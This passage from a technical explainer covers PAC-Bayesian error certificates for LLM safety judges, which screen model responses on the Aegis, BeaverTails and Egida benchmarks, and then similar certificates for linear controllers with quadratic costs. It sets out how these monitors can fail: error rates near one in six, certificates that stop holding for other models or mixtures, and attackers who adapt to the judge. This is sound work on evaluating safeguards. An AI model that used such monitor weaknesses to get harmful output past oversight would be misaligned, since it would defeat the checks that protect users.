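| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

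On BeaverTails, the certified error limits are only slightly above the measured errors, a much smaller gap than in Seeger's results for digits. Even with only 792 examples, the limit is below 40%. But even with a tight certificate, a judge that may be wrong about one response in six is a weak safeguard by itself. The certificate also treats letting an unsafe response through and blocking a safe one as equal errors.

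The certificate holds only for the system that produced the examples. Lamb and colleagues list what must stay fixed: the weights of the model under supervision, the procedure for generating text from it, the system prompt, and the distribution of users' prompts. For BeaverTails, the model under supervision is Alpaca-7B, so an operator who supervises a different model can't apply the 16.9% to it.

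Egida's responses come from ten models, and the certificate covers only the mixture. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, the limit for any one model would be ten times the limit for the mixture, or more than 100%.

Lamb and colleagues note that recomputing the bound for an unchanged adaptor takes one pass over labelled examples from the new source. The binomial bound is then a better choice, because the new examples played no part in training. If a judge erred on 16% of 792 new examples, the binomial bound at δ = 0.05 would be 18.3%, about half the PAC-Bayes limit on Egida.

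The certificate also requires that the underlying language model was fixed without using the certification examples. If those examples did influence the model, the theorem would no longer apply. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that the benchmarks were in its training data, but this is hard for an outsider to check. An operator can avoid this doubt by certifying with fresh examples collected after the model's release.

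A certificate can cover hostile prompts if the sample contains them, as it does with Egida, which consists of attempts to trick a model into unsafe behaviour. But if attackers adapt to the judge, the distribution of prompts changes and the certificate no longer applies. The certificate also measures only agreement with the labels, which in Egida are majority votes of five annotators.

### Certificates for controllers

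For a controller, an example is a whole run of the system under random disturbances, and the loss is the cost of that run. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) dates this line of work to 2018, when Majumdar and Goldstein certified robot policies for environments the robots had not encountered.

Most of that work assumes that the cost has a fixed maximum. Engineers usually prefer a quadratic cost, which has no maximum, so the standard theorem doesn't cover it. Herceg derives certificates for quadratic costs in linear systems by assuming that the disturbances are Gaussian. The Gaussian can have any shape, and one version of the bound uses a shape estimated from data and adds an allowance for the estimation error. The Gaussian assumption is much stronger than what PAC-Bayes needs for classification, where the distribution can be anything.

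Deterministic deployment is much easier for controllers than for classifiers. Herceg describes each controller by how the whole system responds to disturbances, which makes the quadratic cost convex. The cost of the average response is therefore never higher than the average cost over the posterior, so an engineer can deploy the posterior mean without doubling the bound, which is impossible for the 0–1 loss of a classifier.

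Herceg's experiments again use a simulated double integrator. With a small or moderate number of training runs, optimising the whole posterior and deploying its mean gave a lower loss on new runs than optimising a single controller. The certificate assumes that disturbances in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. A drone certified in calm air would therefore need new runs, or a penalty like the one for Wasserstein shifts, before its certificate could be relied on in a storm.
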